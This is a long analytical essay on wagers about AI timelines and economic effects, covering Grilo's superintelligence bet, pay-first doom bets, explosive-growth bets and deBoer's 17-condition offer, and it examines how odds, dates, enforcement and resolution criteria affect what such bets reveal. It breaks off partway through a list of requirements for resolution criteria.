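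The Metaculus definition requires an AI that can do any task humans could do in 2021 at least as well as the best humans in that field, either directly or by designing other systems to do it. The examples include professional sport, serving food, psychotherapy and making discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.

Grilo listed three conditions under which the bet would be neutral for someone who also planned to donate the winnings. That person had to see a 50% chance of superintelligence by the end of 2028. The two sides had to be equally likely to pay. And the winner's best available donation had to do as much good per dollar whichever way the bet went, which means that *k* is 1.

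A commenter called Pivocajs rejected the offer, arguing that many people who expect superintelligence soon also expect it to go badly. In a simplified version of that view, the bettor either wins $10,000 but is dead, or survives and owes $10,000. No probability makes such a bet attractive, because *k* is zero.

Someone who expects to survive may still object to the bet. Daniel, a commenter in another thread about the offer, argued that by the time Metaculus accepted that superintelligence existed, people would already have made most of the important decisions about AI safety. He thought money might then be worth orders of magnitude less, and compared the offer to a bet on whether the government will announce a nuclear war. Grilo thought the Cuban Missile Crisis was a better comparison, because money could still have reduced the danger then. He added the third condition after this exchange.

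Grilo's main defence was that if a dollar does more good at one time than another, large donors should shift their spending towards that time until the difference disappears. Another commenter, OscarD, doubted that they could, because Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, seemed to him to lack the staff to make enough grants. A small donor's gift in 2025 might therefore do more good than one in 2029.

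Even if donors could move money freely between years, *k* might not equal 1. A donor who saves $10,000 for 2029 will have it whether or not superintelligence has arrived. Saving moves money between years, but only a bet, or an investment whose value depends on AI, can move it from worlds where superintelligence comes early to worlds where it doesn't. So Daniel could be right about *k* even if every large donor had timed its grants perfectly.

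Yanni kyriacos asked who would think it better to bet $10,000 with Grilo than to donate it to make AI go well. Grilo replied that each side expects the bet to move money from the loser's preferred charities to its own. That is a good reason to bet for someone who thinks the event is likely enough to make up for the winnings being worth less, but not for someone who wants to spend the money before superintelligence arrives.

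Prominent people turned down similar bets when Grilo messaged them, but their refusals don't support his suggestion that the more likely explanation was that people did not really believe in short timelines. Someone who gave superintelligence an 80% chance by the end of 2028, and thought a dollar would then be worth ten cents, would be right to refuse, because they would need to put the chance at 91% to accept.

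### A later date, and a question that one organisation controls

Grilo offered to move the deadline to suit the other side. A later deadline raises the chance that superintelligence arrives in time, without changing the stakes. In his example, a bettor expects to receive the money in only 80% of the cases where superintelligence arrives, but is certain to pay after losing. If the deadline is the bettor's median date, the expected result is 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.1, a loss of 10% of the stake. If it is the date by which the bettor thinks superintelligence is 60% likely, the expected result is 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.08, a gain of 8%.

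The chance of being paid reduces the value of promised winnings in the same way as *k*. If both are 80%, a dollar of promised winnings would be worth 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 cents, and the bettor would need a 61% chance of winning to break even. Moving the deadline helps people with mild doubts. But if a dollar of promised winnings were worth only ten cents, the deadline would have to be the date by which the bettor is 91% sure superintelligence will have arrived, and no such date exists for somebody who sees a 10% chance that it never arrives. Grilo accepts that no deadline would work for someone sufficiently pessimistic about getting paid.

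Moving the date still leaves the offer dependent on a single Metaculus question. In January 2026 a commenter, fergusq, pointed out that the question is about how long it will take to get from "weak AGI", a less demanding milestone, to superintelligence. If the definition of weak AGI proves ambiguous, the question might not resolve cleanly even after superintelligence exists. Grilo replied that no money would change hands in that case. This favours neither side but makes the bet worth less to both.

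JBlack, in a different thread, thought the bet was biased against the person betting on superintelligence. A system might reach that level in 2027 but not be recognised until 2030, after Grilo had collected his $10,000. Metaculus might also close before 2029, remove the question or reword it. Grilo wins if the question does not resolve in time, so in each case the other bettor could be right about the technology and still lose because an organisation failed to act.

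He offered to cancel the bet if Metaculus changed its criteria, unless both sides agreed to continue. That would deal with rewording, but not with the possibility that superintelligence exists by the end of 2028 and is recognised only later. A clause allowing a later judgement on whether it had existed by then would help more, as would naming a substitute for Metaculus.

### Paying the pessimist first

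Pivocajs suggested a different remedy, in which Grilo would pay the other person $10,000 at once and get it back, with something extra, if that person is still alive in January 2029. In this pay-first bet, the pessimist (the person who expects disaster) receives the money while it is still useful and doesn't need to collect anything after the disaster.

A pessimist who receives *A* now and repays *R* if the world survives has an expected repayment of (1 − *D*) × *R*, where *D* is the probability of disaster. Setting that equal to *A* gives a break-even probability of *D* = 1 − *A*/*R*, before interest. Pivocajs would not have accepted $10,000 now in return for repaying $20,000 later, which breaks even at 50%, but would have started to consider repaying $15,000, which breaks even at 33%.

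The model for these bets is one that Caplan (2017) announced in January 2017. His opponent was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning that AI could destroy humanity. Caplan, an economist who thought the worry fanciful, paid Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Under the terms printed in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the world hasn't ended if biological humans are still running around on the surface of the Earth, which leaves little room for argument about survival. The terms also let Caplan's heirs collect if he dies, and require Yudkowsky's main heir to pay if Yudkowsky dies and leaves that heir more than $200.

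Ignoring investment returns, the break-even probability is 1 − 100/200, or 50%. If the pessimist can earn a real return of *r* a year for *t* years, the break-even probability becomes 1 − *A* × (1 + *r*)^*t* / *R*. At 5% a year above inflation, $100 would grow to about $189 over the almost 13 years of the bet, so Yudkowsky would gain from the bet at any probability of disaster above about 6%. Caplan calls it mainly a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%, the rate at which his $100 would double in that time without the bet.

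Greg Colbourn, who thinks that AI is likely to kill everyone, has since made several deals in which the other party pays up front. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024), Grilo gives €10,000 to PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027, they must transfer €20,000, adjusted for US inflation, in January 2028. The money goes to Grilo or an organisation he names, by default The Humane League, an animal welfare charity.

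Grilo puts the risk of human extinction at about one in ten million a year, so for him the main risk is that Colbourn won't pay. He assumed that his €10,000 would otherwise grow by 5% a year, or about 20% over the term, so he needed to receive 60% of the promised €20,000 to break even. He expected to get 90% of the potential benefit. On that estimate, the bet would produce about €8,000 in extra donations.

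Ignoring interest, Colbourn would break even at a 50% chance of extinction before 2028, but accepting the bet doesn't show that he thought the chance was higher. He told other commenters that he saw about a 50% chance of never having to repay. Grilo says that Colbourn's median date for extinction was slightly after January 2028, so he expected to lose a little money. But Colbourn thought €10,000 for PauseAI in 2024 was worth much more than €20,000 in 2028, and he hoped that his investments would more than double.

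In a March 2025 deal, a forum user called bruce gave $5,000 to PauseAI US, and Colbourn promised to repay $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, adjusted for inflation. Colbourn owes each payment only if more than a billion biological humans are alive when it falls due (bruce, 2025, *Legal template for conditional gift deed*). One commenter preferred to call the arrangement a "donation trade".

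The total repayment is $7,500, so the simple formula gives a break-even probability of 1 − 5,000/7,500, or 33%. This is an average over the two dates, so it does not show what Colbourn would need to believe about the period after the first payment. If he saw no chance of a catastrophe on that scale before July 2026, he would need to put the chance by January 2028 at 57% to break even. If he saw a 10% chance by July 2026, he would need 50% by January 2028, because 0.9 × $3,125 + 0.5 × $4,375 = $5,000.

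In 2026 Colbourn also became the second person to accept Caplan's end-of-the-world terms. Caplan thinks this is a much better deal than his first, since he will double his money in under four years instead of nearly thirteen. Colbourn could argue that rapid AI progress since 2017 has strengthened the pessimist's side.

The table shows how much a deal's length matters. The fourth column assumes that the pessimist could earn 5% a year above inflation, and the last column gives the yearly interest above inflation that the pessimist pays if the world survives.

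| Deal | Paid first, then repaid | Break-even before interest | Break-even with a 5% return | Interest paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100, then $200 | 50% | 6% | 5.5% |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000, then €20,000 | 50% | 40% | 21% |
| bruce and Colbourn, 2025 | $5,000, then $7,500 in two parts | 33% | 26% | 21% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | $250, then $500 | 50% | about 40% | about 19% or more |

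Colbourn pays about the same interest rate on his deals with Grilo and bruce, despite the difference between 50% and 33%, because he has to repay bruce sooner.

### Would a loan be cheaper?

Zach Stein-Perlman argued that Colbourn had made a bad bet with Grilo because he could have taken out a bank loan instead. A borrower also gets money now and repays more later, and nobody repays the bank if everyone dies first. Colbourn could borrow €10,000, give it to PauseAI and repay about €15,000 four years later. That would leave him better off than the bet would if the world survived, and no worse off if it didn't.

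Colbourn gave two replies in the comments under *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*. He had no stable income, so banks wouldn't lend to him. He could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10% a year, but the rate might rise above 15%, and he might lose the assets he had pledged. He also wanted to show how seriously he took the danger by betting his own money. He thought a much smaller bet would have had less effect, since Caplan and Yudkowsky had already made one.

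By his own figures, the loan would still have been cheaper. Over the roughly three years and eight months of the bet, a €10,000 debt would grow to about €14,200 at 10% interest and €16,700 at 15%. He promised Grilo €20,000 plus inflation. For the extra €3,300 or more, he got publicity and avoided the risk that a fall in cryptocurrency prices would force a sale of his assets. He said signalling was his main motive. If it was worth that much to him, the bet may have been a sensible choice, but the price he accepted is then a poor guide to his probability of extinction.

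Cheap credit also limits what people can learn about the bettors' beliefs from any pay-first bet. If Colbourn could have borrowed as much as he liked at 5%, the return Grilo expected on his investments, he would have had no financial reason to pay Grilo more than that, however certain he was that the world would end. Grilo would have wanted more than 5% to make the bet worthwhile. Their bet was possible partly because Colbourn's borrowing rate was higher than the return Grilo expected.

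Caplan turns the argument against the pessimists by saying he has never met one who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years. That is a fair test of someone who is certain of disaster and cares only about personal spending. At one point in the comments, Colbourn put the chance of doom at about 60%. By that estimate, a borrower still has about a 40% chance of living with the debts, and may care more about preventing the disaster than about spending before it comes.

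### Splitting a long bet into short ones

Long bets also tie up money, regardless of how the event would affect the money's value. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (2022), Barnett and Besiroglu offered to bet that at most one of seven AI milestones would occur by 2030. The person on the other side would risk $3,000 to win $1,000. A commenter objected that locking up money for eight years to earn 33% was worse than putting it in an index fund. That return is 3.7% a year, even for someone certain to win.

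Barnett and Besiroglu expected that distant payments would give people little reason to bet, so they offered to use a procedure Besiroglu had described, in which the two sides make a series of two-year contracts until the final date.

Ana and Ben could split a ten-year bet into five two-year contracts. Suppose the claim is that an AI system will run a national government by the end of 2036. For each two-year period, Ana thinks there is a 20% chance of this happening if it hasn't happened already, and Ben thinks there is a 5% chance. In each contract, Ana stakes $100 against Ben's $900, so the break-even probability is 10%. If the event doesn't happen within the two years, she pays him $100 and they start again. Neither has to set aside the full ten-year stake, and they can adjust the odds between contracts as they learn more. But either can also walk away after two years, and if Ana wins,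 her money still arrives after the event, so the short contracts reduce the loss from waiting without changing *k*.

Ben could pay Ana earlier if they settled each contract against a published forecast. Suppose Metaculus gives the claim 30% when they start and their scale is $1,000, or $10 per percentage point. If the forecast is 45% two years later, Ben pays Ana $150. If it is 20%, she pays him $100. They then start the next contract from the new figure. When the claim is settled, the forecast moves to 100% or 0%, so over all the contracts Ana receives a net $700 if she wins and Ben receives a net $300 if he does. A single bet at a 30% break-even would produce the same totals, but with these contracts much of the money may change hands before the claim is settled.

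This works for Ana only if other forecasters come to share her view before the event happens. If the event surprises everyone, the largest payment still comes after it. During the early contracts she is also betting on other people's opinions, so she can lose money for several years even if she is right about AI.

### Making sure that the loser pays

Paying the pessimist first puts all the risk of nonpayment on the other bettor. Once Grilo has sent his €10,000, he depends on Colbourn to pay in 2028. Sasha, who was considering similar bets, thought a sincere pessimist would be hard to trust, because someone who expects the world to end and thinks money might prevent it has a strong reason to spend everything now and worry about the debt later.

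Colbourn answered that he put the chance of doom at about 60%, and that people who pursue short-term gain by damaging what everyone shares had helped to create the danger from AI. He said he valued his public reputation more than the sums he was betting. Grilo found Colbourn's altruistic motive reassuring, and expected the world of 2028 to look much as it does now, which would give Colbourn little excuse for withholding the money. Relying on reputation requires no setup, but it protects the creditor only while the debtor cares what people think. The winner may also have to pursue the loser for payment. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, the bettor who thought he had won reports asking Remmelt, the loser, for payment.

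Escrow, where a third party holds the money until the result is known, would protect the winner better. It suits ordinary bets, and Long Bets gets the same protection by collecting both stakes at the start. But escrow defeats the purpose of a pay-first bet, because Colbourn would have to lock up at least €20,000 to receive €10,000. He could instead give €10,000 of that money to PauseAI himself and keep the rest. Smart contracts, programs that hold cryptocurrency and release it automatically, would require him to lock up even more to cover a fall in the cryptocurrency's price.

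A house is better collateral, since its owner can go on using it. Colbourn considered pledging a rental property in England, but somebody who had consulted a lawyer told him the contract would probably be unenforceable. A commenter named Jason warned that a promise secured on a house might count as a mortgage. Lending rules, including limits on interest, might then apply even if gambling law allowed the bet.

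Gambling law differs from place to place. In Great Britain, under section 335 of the Gambling Act 2005, a contract related to gambling can be enforced unless it is unlawful for some other reason. In New York, section 5-401 of the General Obligations Law makes bets on any "unknown or contingent event" unlawful and contracts based on them void. Sending the winnings to charity does not obviously exempt a bet from the New York rule.

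A direct donation reduces how much the parties have to trust each other. When Grilo and bruce gave their money straight to campaign groups, Colbourn did not have to rely on them for anything later, and they could see that he would not spend it on himself. The repayment can also go directly to a charity. Colbourn thought donations made such deals easier to arrange, but a donation at the start does not secure the one due at the end.

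The deed was meant to strengthen that second promise. Under English law, a properly signed and witnessed deed can bind someone who promises a gift even if the other side gives nothing in return. bruce published the template so that others could make similar deals, but warned that it was only the most accessible option and did not guarantee enforcement. A court might also treat the arrangement as a bet or a loan if it worked like one, even though the deed called it a "gift".

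Colbourn's first payment to bruce fell due in July 2026. The deed required the world to have only one billion people at that point, and it had over eight billion. Neither man appears to have said publicly whether Colbourn paid, and Colbourn's recent forum comments do not mention it. People seldom announce when they pay a debt on time, so the silence is weak evidence of default.

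## How offers and counter-offers changed the terms

Few people accept a bet on AI as first worded. They ask for a later date, better odds, or a clause that rules out some way of losing. Grilo, for example, was willing to give a later date to anyone who would bet on superintelligence. Two negotiations from 2026 are documented well enough to trace such changes. In August, an economist and a philosopher agreed on the terms of a bet on economic growth within two days. In February, a writer published 17 conditions for a bet on the American economy, the man he had challenged asked for a different date, and no bet followed.

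### A growth bet agreed in two days

On 14 August 2026 the economist Benjamin Moll, who doubted that AI would drive explosive economic growth, posted on X to propose a bet about it. The philosopher William MacAskill replied with his own terms the same day, and by 16 August the two of them and three other people had reached a deal. Moll (2026) set out the agreed terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* and linked to the main posts from the negotiation.

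The bet is on whether US real GDP per capita (output per person after inflation) will grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 between them that it will, and Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 that it won't. The odds are therefore 4:1, and the break-even probability is 20%.

An economic model from the AI company Anthropic gives a sense of how high the threshold is. In the most extreme of the model's three scenarios, AI systems repeatedly improve themselves and do nearly all knowledge work, and the economy grows by 15% a year, according to Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?*. Anthropic does not offer this scenario as a forecast. Even that growth might not be enough for MacAskill, because if the population grew by 0.5% in the same year, output per person would rise by 14.4% (1.15/1.005 − 1).

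Moll's document gives the final terms but not those in the first two posts, so it doesn't show who gave way on the odds. It does link to the 15 August posts in which each man added a clause protecting his own side.

Moll's clause prevents MacAskill from winning just because the economy rebounds from a recession. Suppose output per person falls from $70,000 to $60,000 in a deep slump and climbs back to $69,500 a year later. That is growth of 15.8% in a year, although people are still slightly poorer than before the slump. Without the clause, MacAskill would win even if the recession had nothing to do with AI. The agreed test compares each quarter with the highest quarter on record up to a year earlier, so output per person would have to reach $80,500. The clause also means that MacAskill would not win if AI drove output per person from $60,000 to $78,000 in the year after the slump, even though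 that is growth of 30%.

Under MacAskill's clause, only humans count as population. Suppose output rises by 20% in a year when there are 350 million people, and government statisticians start including 35 million AI systems in the population. Official output per head would rise by only 1.2/1.1 − 1, or about 9%, and Moll could win even though output per human had grown by 20%. Nobody counts AI systems that way in 2026, but the bet is about a world in which the economy has changed radically. Moll gives up nothing by accepting the clause if he wants to win only when growth has stayed slow.

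Another rule covers close results. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which publishes the figures, normally issues three estimates for each quarter. If a release shows growth between 14.5% and 15.5%, the two sides wait for the third estimate, so neither can win on an early number that the BEA soon corrects. Outside that band they don't wait, and later revisions can't reopen a settled bet. A first estimate of 15.6% would therefore settle the bet for MacAskill's side even if the BEA cut it to 14.9% a month later. A wider band would prevent more of these errors but delay some payments.

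The terms are weakest on how to settle a dispute, for example if the BEA abandons the series. A neutral arbiter then decides, but the two sides have not named one, so they would have to agree on a person when each already knew which ruling it wanted.

### Who pays whom

The $300,000 is made up of three separate bets. MacAskill staked $10,000 against $40,000 from Moll, while Albanie and Cohen each staked $25,000 against $100,000 from Ho. Keeping the bets separate let the total grow without anyone having to guarantee a stranger's debt. If Ho failed to pay, Albanie and Cohen would lose out, but Moll would still owe only the $40,000 he bet against MacAskill. Nobody has put money in escrow, so all five rely on each other's reputations.

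Only one of the three bets is a donation bet. If growth explodes, MacAskill wins and Moll will send $40,000 to a charity working on AI safety, AI governance or reducing existential risk. The document's wording, "a charity he chooses", leaves it unclear which of the two men chooses. If Moll wins, he keeps MacAskill's $10,000. Albanie, Cohen and Ho would also take any winnings in cash.

MacAskill's 20% is harder to interpret because money for AI safety may do less good once growth has exploded. The parties adjust all payments for consumer prices and settle as soon as a qualifying quarter appears instead of waiting until 2034, but neither rule solves this problem. If MacAskill thought a dollar would do half as much good by then, he would need a probability of 10/(10 + 0.5 × 40), or 33%, to break even.

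*A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reported the deal as implying a probability of 20%, as most readers would. The post's author, known for calling a bet "a tax on bullshit", thought neither side was bluffing and said he would side with Moll.

### Two earlier bets on explosive growth

Matthew Barnett, who had offered a bet on AI milestones in 2022, made two similar growth bets in 2023. Caplan's *Explosive Growth Bet* gives the terms of both. Barnett made the first with Ted Sanders, who thought AI was very unlikely to greatly speed up growth by 2043. Caplan then took the same side as Sanders against Barnett, in his own version of the bet.

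| Bet | What must happen | Deadline | Stakes | Payments rise with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett and Sanders | World output or world energy use exceeds 130% of its previous yearly peak | 1 January 2043 | $1,000 against $4,000 | The US stock market |
| Barnett and Caplan | World output exceeds 130% of its previous yearly peak | 1 January 2043 | $500 against $2,000 | The US stock market |
| MacAskill and Moll | US output per person exceeds its previous peak by 15% | End of 2033 | $10,000 against $40,000 | Consumer prices |

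Both of Barnett's bets already measured growth from a previous peak, so he could not win them through a rebound from a slump. The main difference between them is that Caplan's version drops the energy test. That test could help Barnett if AI systems produced things that statisticians struggled to value, because energy can be measured without prices. It would also let him win if the world built power stations for data centres that added little to the economy. In accepting Caplan's version, Barnett gave up this second way of winning and got the same 4:1 odds.

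Caplan's stated reasons leave some doubt about whether he had the right threshold in mind. He expects building permits and other political bottlenecks to hold AI back, and asks how world output could "more than double in a year". But Barnett wins if output reaches 130% of its previous peak, which is growth of 30%. Caplan may have misread this as growth *of* 130%, which would be more than a doubling, or he may have been mocking what Barnett expects in the longer run. Writing "grows by more than 30%" in the terms would have made the threshold clearer.

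He and Barnett tied the payments to the S&P 500 share index because, if Barnett is right, $2,000 "will be a trivial sum in 2043". This protects the winner from inflation and also changes the effective odds. Suppose that by 2043 shares have risen threefold after inflation if growth stays normal, and tenfold if it explodes. Barnett then stands to lose $1,500 or win $20,000, so his break-even probability is 1,500/21,500, or 7%, rather than the 20% implied by the stated odds. If a dollar would be worth only 30 cents to him after explosive growth, his break-even probability returns to 20%. Indexing to shares therefore roughly corrects for money losing its value after explosive growth, but it works well only if shares rise by about as much as money's usefulness falls. Moll and MacAskill's consumer-price rule does not correct for this loss of value.

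All three bets have 4:1 odds, although MacAskill needs half as much growth as Barnett, in one country, and has about twelve fewer years for it to happen. The bets can't be read as a trend in opinion, because different people made them and the payments work differently.

Caplan and Barnett also agreed to call their bet off if either of them dies, whereas Caplan's 2017 terms with Yudkowsky let his heirs collect. Caplan later took about a month to agree on the terms of a bet with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Caplan writes in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* that Karnofsky suspected AI would change the world economy dramatically but couldn't say whether for better or worse. Karnofsky would have lost a bet on fast growth if AI wrecked the economy, so the two men bet on whether the economy would change dramatically in either direction by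 the end of 2044.

### DeBoer's 17 conditions

The writer Freddie deBoer also wanted his bet to cover both directions. In February 2026 he offered the blogger Scott Alexander a $5,000 bet that AI would not seriously disrupt the US economy within three years. Kling's *AI and the Economy* quotes him as saying that he used economic statistics because vague terms such as "AGI" let people "move the goalposts endlessly".

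Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* reproduces all 17 conditions. DeBoer wins only if every one of them is true on 14 February 2029. They include these:

- unemployment is no higher than 18%;
- GDP, after inflation, is between 30% below and 35% above its level in February 2026;
- the S&P 500 is between 60% below and 225% above its level in February 2026;
- labour productivity has not grown by more than 8% in any year or 20% over the three years;
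- no "BLS occupational category" has lost half or more of its jobs.

(The BLS is the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which counts American jobs.)

Many readers thought the limits absurdly generous to deBoer. He evidently explained his difficulty in a comment under Kling's essay, which refers to "my 18% unemployment figure". Unemployment had reached 15% only about five years earlier for reasons unrelated to AI, and he found it hard to choose limits that another such shock would not break. Each condition he set was easy to meet, but he needed all of them to hold.

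### Why 17 safe conditions are not a safe bet

If each condition has a 90% chance of holding and they are independent, the chance that all 17 hold is 0.9^17, or about 17%. They are not independent, because a collapse in employment would probably cause several to fail at once, while nearly all of them would hold through three calm years. The more the failures overlap, the better deBoer's chances are.

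Overlap among the conditions can help him only up to a point, because he needs all of them to hold, and that can't be more likely than the least likely condition holding. Traders on Manifold, a forecasting site that uses play money, thought the condition about occupational categories was the least likely to hold. In Manifold's *Will the US economy still be "normal"*, which gave each condition a separate probability, they put it at 71% on 19 April 2026, the same as on 8 March. Productivity came next at 78%, and the other 15 ranged from 85% to 92%.

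Multiplying those 17 prices gives 8%, which would be deBoer's chance of winning if the conditions were independent. His chance can't exceed 71%. Traders in the market on the whole set gave him 60% on 18 February and 61% on 23 February. The separate prices come from different dates, so the comparison is inexact, but 61% is much closer to 71% than to 8%. Traders evidently expected the conditions to fail together or not at all. The separate prices may also be too low. Someone who buys at 92% ties up play money for almost three years to earn 9%, so few traders have much reason to bid a near-certain condition up to 99%.

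The occupational clause was weak because deBoer had not defined "category". The official classification has just over 20 major groups, such as healthcare support, and more than 800 detailed occupations, such as interpreters and translators. One trader assumed that "category" meant the major groups. Another replied that the BLS manual uses the word for the detailed occupations, and pointed out that AI already threatens translators.

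The difference is large even without AI. Suppose every category has a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing half its jobs in three years for an ordinary reason, such as a change in fashion or a reclassification. With 23 major groups, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999^23, or about 2%. With 800 detailed occupations, it is 1 − 0.999^800, or 55%, so DeBoer could lose more often than not even if the economy had hardly changed.

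Kling saw the same danger and imagined a tiny sub-category falling from 200,000 jobs to 100,000. Apart from that risk, he gave deBoer about a 60% chance of winning. zeshen, in *zeshen's Shortform*, sided with deBoer on every condition except this one. Prediction-market traders call the victim of such a clause a "rulescuck", which Alexander, in *Mantic Monday*, defines as someone who loses an otherwise far-sighted bet on a technicality.

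A trader called moozooh refused to bet on the market because the wrong man could win under its terms. If the economy grew by almost 35% in three years, deBoer would win, even though such extraordinary growth would be much closer to Alexander's view of AI. If one small occupation collapsed while everything else stayed normal, Alexander would win. This seems the best criticism of the offer, since in both cases the result would mislead anyone who used it to judge the two men.

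DeBoer could have fixed the clause by naming the major groups or setting a minimum number of jobs. He could also have allowed a few failures, as Marcus and Brundage did by requiring eight tasks out of ten, so that a single badly worded condition could not decide the bet. If 17 independent conditions each have a 90% chance of holding, there is a 76% chance that at least 15 hold.

### Alexander asks for 2036

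Alexander turned down the three-year version. Precariat Musings' *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* (2026) quotes his reply, in which he wrote that his median date for AGI was around the early 2030s and that effects this large might take a few more years to reach the economy. He countered, "If you want to make the same bet for 2036, I'm game."

The later date could be read as a retreat by Alexander. He helped to write *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems surpass humans by the end of 2027, so a sceptic could reasonably expect him to bet on visible effects by 2029. The later date also gives him seven more years before the bet could prove him wrong. TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), a short summary of an interview, attributes this reading to deBoer but paraphrases him rather than quoting him.

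The other reading is that Alexander was simply stating a longer forecast correctly. In *My AI Opinions*, published later, he defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2034. He then expects a delay before AI actually does half of those jobs, with a 25% chance that it lasts less than three years and a 50% chance that it lasts less than ten. If the two are independent, the chance of AGI by 2027 followed by a delay of under three years is 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6%. That would bring mass automation by 2030 at the latest, and deBoer's deadline was in early 2029. Someone with these views should refuse an even bet on 2029 unless he expects one of the conditions to fail because of a smaller change or bad wording.

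Alexander's numbers fit the second reading better. They don't rule out the first, because he published them after deBoer's challenge and says in the same essay that he now goes by later dates than those in *AI 2027*, though changing his forecast isn't the same as dodging. DeBoer's three-year limit would have been a fairer test of Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI. Precariat Musings quotes him as saying that same month that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months.

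If anything, 2036 looks early for Alexander. In the scenario he thinks most likely, AGI arrives in 2031, but AI doesn't take over more than half of all jobs until the late 2030s. To favour an even bet on 2036, he has to expect some condition to break well before the late 2030s.

It might, for a reason that has little to do with AI. DeBoer chose limits for three years, and several of them would be easy to break in ten:

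| What would break the condition | Yearly change needed over three years | Yearly change needed over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| GDP rises by more than 35% | +10.5% | +3.0% |
| The S&P 500 rises by more than 225% | +48% | +12.5% |
| Productivity rises by more than 20% in total | +6.3% | +1.8% |
| An occupational category loses half its jobs | −21% | −7% |

The US economy has had long stretches in which productivity grew faster than 1.8% a year. With the limits unchanged, Alexander could therefore win in 2036 even if deBoer would call the decade normal. Alexander's reply, as quoted, offered "the same bet" with a new date and did not mention adjusting the limits, perhaps because he meant it as an invitation to work out the details. But the new date changed the bet, and deBoer had good reason not to accept the offer as it stood.

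Alexander could also have kept deBoer's date and asked for different odds. If he thought there was a 15% chance that the economy would break a condition by February 2029, he could have offered $500 against deBoer's $4,500, a bet that breaks even at 10%. To accept, deBoer would have had to be more than 90% sure that all 17 conditions would hold. A refusal would have shown that he was less certain of a normal economy than his mockery of the opposite view suggested, or that he had noticed the problem with his occupational clause.

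### What each kind of counter-offer reveals

An observer can learn the most about probabilities from a request for different odds, because the person asking has accepted the other terms. For example, Ana might accept a bet on an event at 4:1 but refuse it at 3:1. If money keeps its value, her acceptance puts her probability above 20% and her refusal puts it below 25%. Moll's document lists no refused odds, so it gives only one limit for each man's probability, above 20% for MacAskill and below 20% for Moll.

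Changing the *date* can help two people find where they disagree. Suppose Ana gives a disruption a 10% chance by 2029 and a 60% chance by 2036, and Ben gives it 5% and 15%. With a $1,000 pot, their combined expected gain is $50 for the earlier date and $450 for the later one, so Ana has an honest reason to prefer 2036. Opposed views of AI often imply similar forecasts for the next few years, which is one reason why Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had such trouble finding something to bet on. Kling's view also depended on the date. He favoured deBoer over three years but expected many or all of the limits to fall within six or eight.

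An observer can tell a longer forecast from a retreat by asking for a probability at both dates. If Ana says 10% for 2029 and will bet at matching odds, she has made a forecast that people can check soon. If she gives no number for 2029 and has previously said the disruption was imminent, the charge that she is retreating is stronger.

By discussing a new *threshold*, the two sides can learn how each imagines the change. Ben might think 15% growth in a year is barely possible and 30% is impossible. Ana might think that an economy able to grow by 15% would soon grow by 30%, so raising the threshold would hardly lower her probability. They would discover this difference if they made two small bets at different thresholds instead of one large bet.

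When bettors argue over the threshold, their real disagreement is sometimes about the measure. Trammell argues in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* that real GDP works well for comparing countries in a given year but is a poor guide to which of several possible technological futures is most prosperous. If he is right, Moll could win the bet in a world that MacAskill would regard as transformed. Lowering the threshold from 15% to 10% would not reliably fix that, so they would need to measure something else.

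An *exclusion* can clear up a misunderstanding or reveal a deeper disagreement. Moll and MacAskill added theirs within a day of the first offer, which suggests that they already had roughly the same claim in mind. If a clause makes one side demand very different odds, the two sides probably disagreed largely about the case it excludes. For example, removing deBoer's occupational clause would raise the ceiling on his chances from 71% to 78%. If that change made a trader much more confident that deBoer would win, the trader had been more worried about translators than about the economy.

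DeBoer set unemployment at 18% because he feared shocks unrelated to AI. He might instead have proposed an exclusion, calling the bet off if there was a major war or a pandemic, and asked for a limit nearer 10%, which would have been a sharper test. He would have needed to define both events precisely, and an ordinary recession would still have been a problem, because the two men would probably have argued about whether AI had caused it.

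The size of the *stake* is the hardest to interpret. Caplan risked half as much as Sanders at the same odds, but he wasn't necessarily half as confident. Ho risked five times as much as Moll, but he may have had more money to spare. An observer learns a little more when the same person accepts 4:1 for $100 and refuses it for $10,000, though the refusal may still come from a tight budget, a fear that the opponent knows something, or doubt about getting paid.

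## Choosing resolution criteria that can be observed

Readers of deBoer's offer were arguing about the word "category" before anyone had accepted the bet. Decision analysts check for this kind of problem with the *clairvoyance test*. The wording passes if a person who knew everything that would happen could name the winner without asking what the bettors meant.

The last of nine predictions in the 2026 edition of the *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, was "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the review doesn't define AGI, so nobody can say what would count against the prediction. Lee contrasts this with the definition used by LEAP, a panel of experts and experienced forecasters: an AI that outperforms a top-10% expert at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times the cost of a person. A clairvoyant might still ask how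 to divide work into tasks, but that is a much smaller question than what AGI means.

A claim can pass the test and still be useless for a bet. Ren and Khoja (2025), in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, see a 65% chance that "drop-in remote workers" will exist by the end of 2027, meaning AI systems that join a firm like new employees and work alone for weeks. A system counts even if the company that built it uses it only internally. A clairvoyant could look inside the company, but Ana and Ben couldn't. They need a criterion that meets five requirements:

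- both sides can see the evidence;
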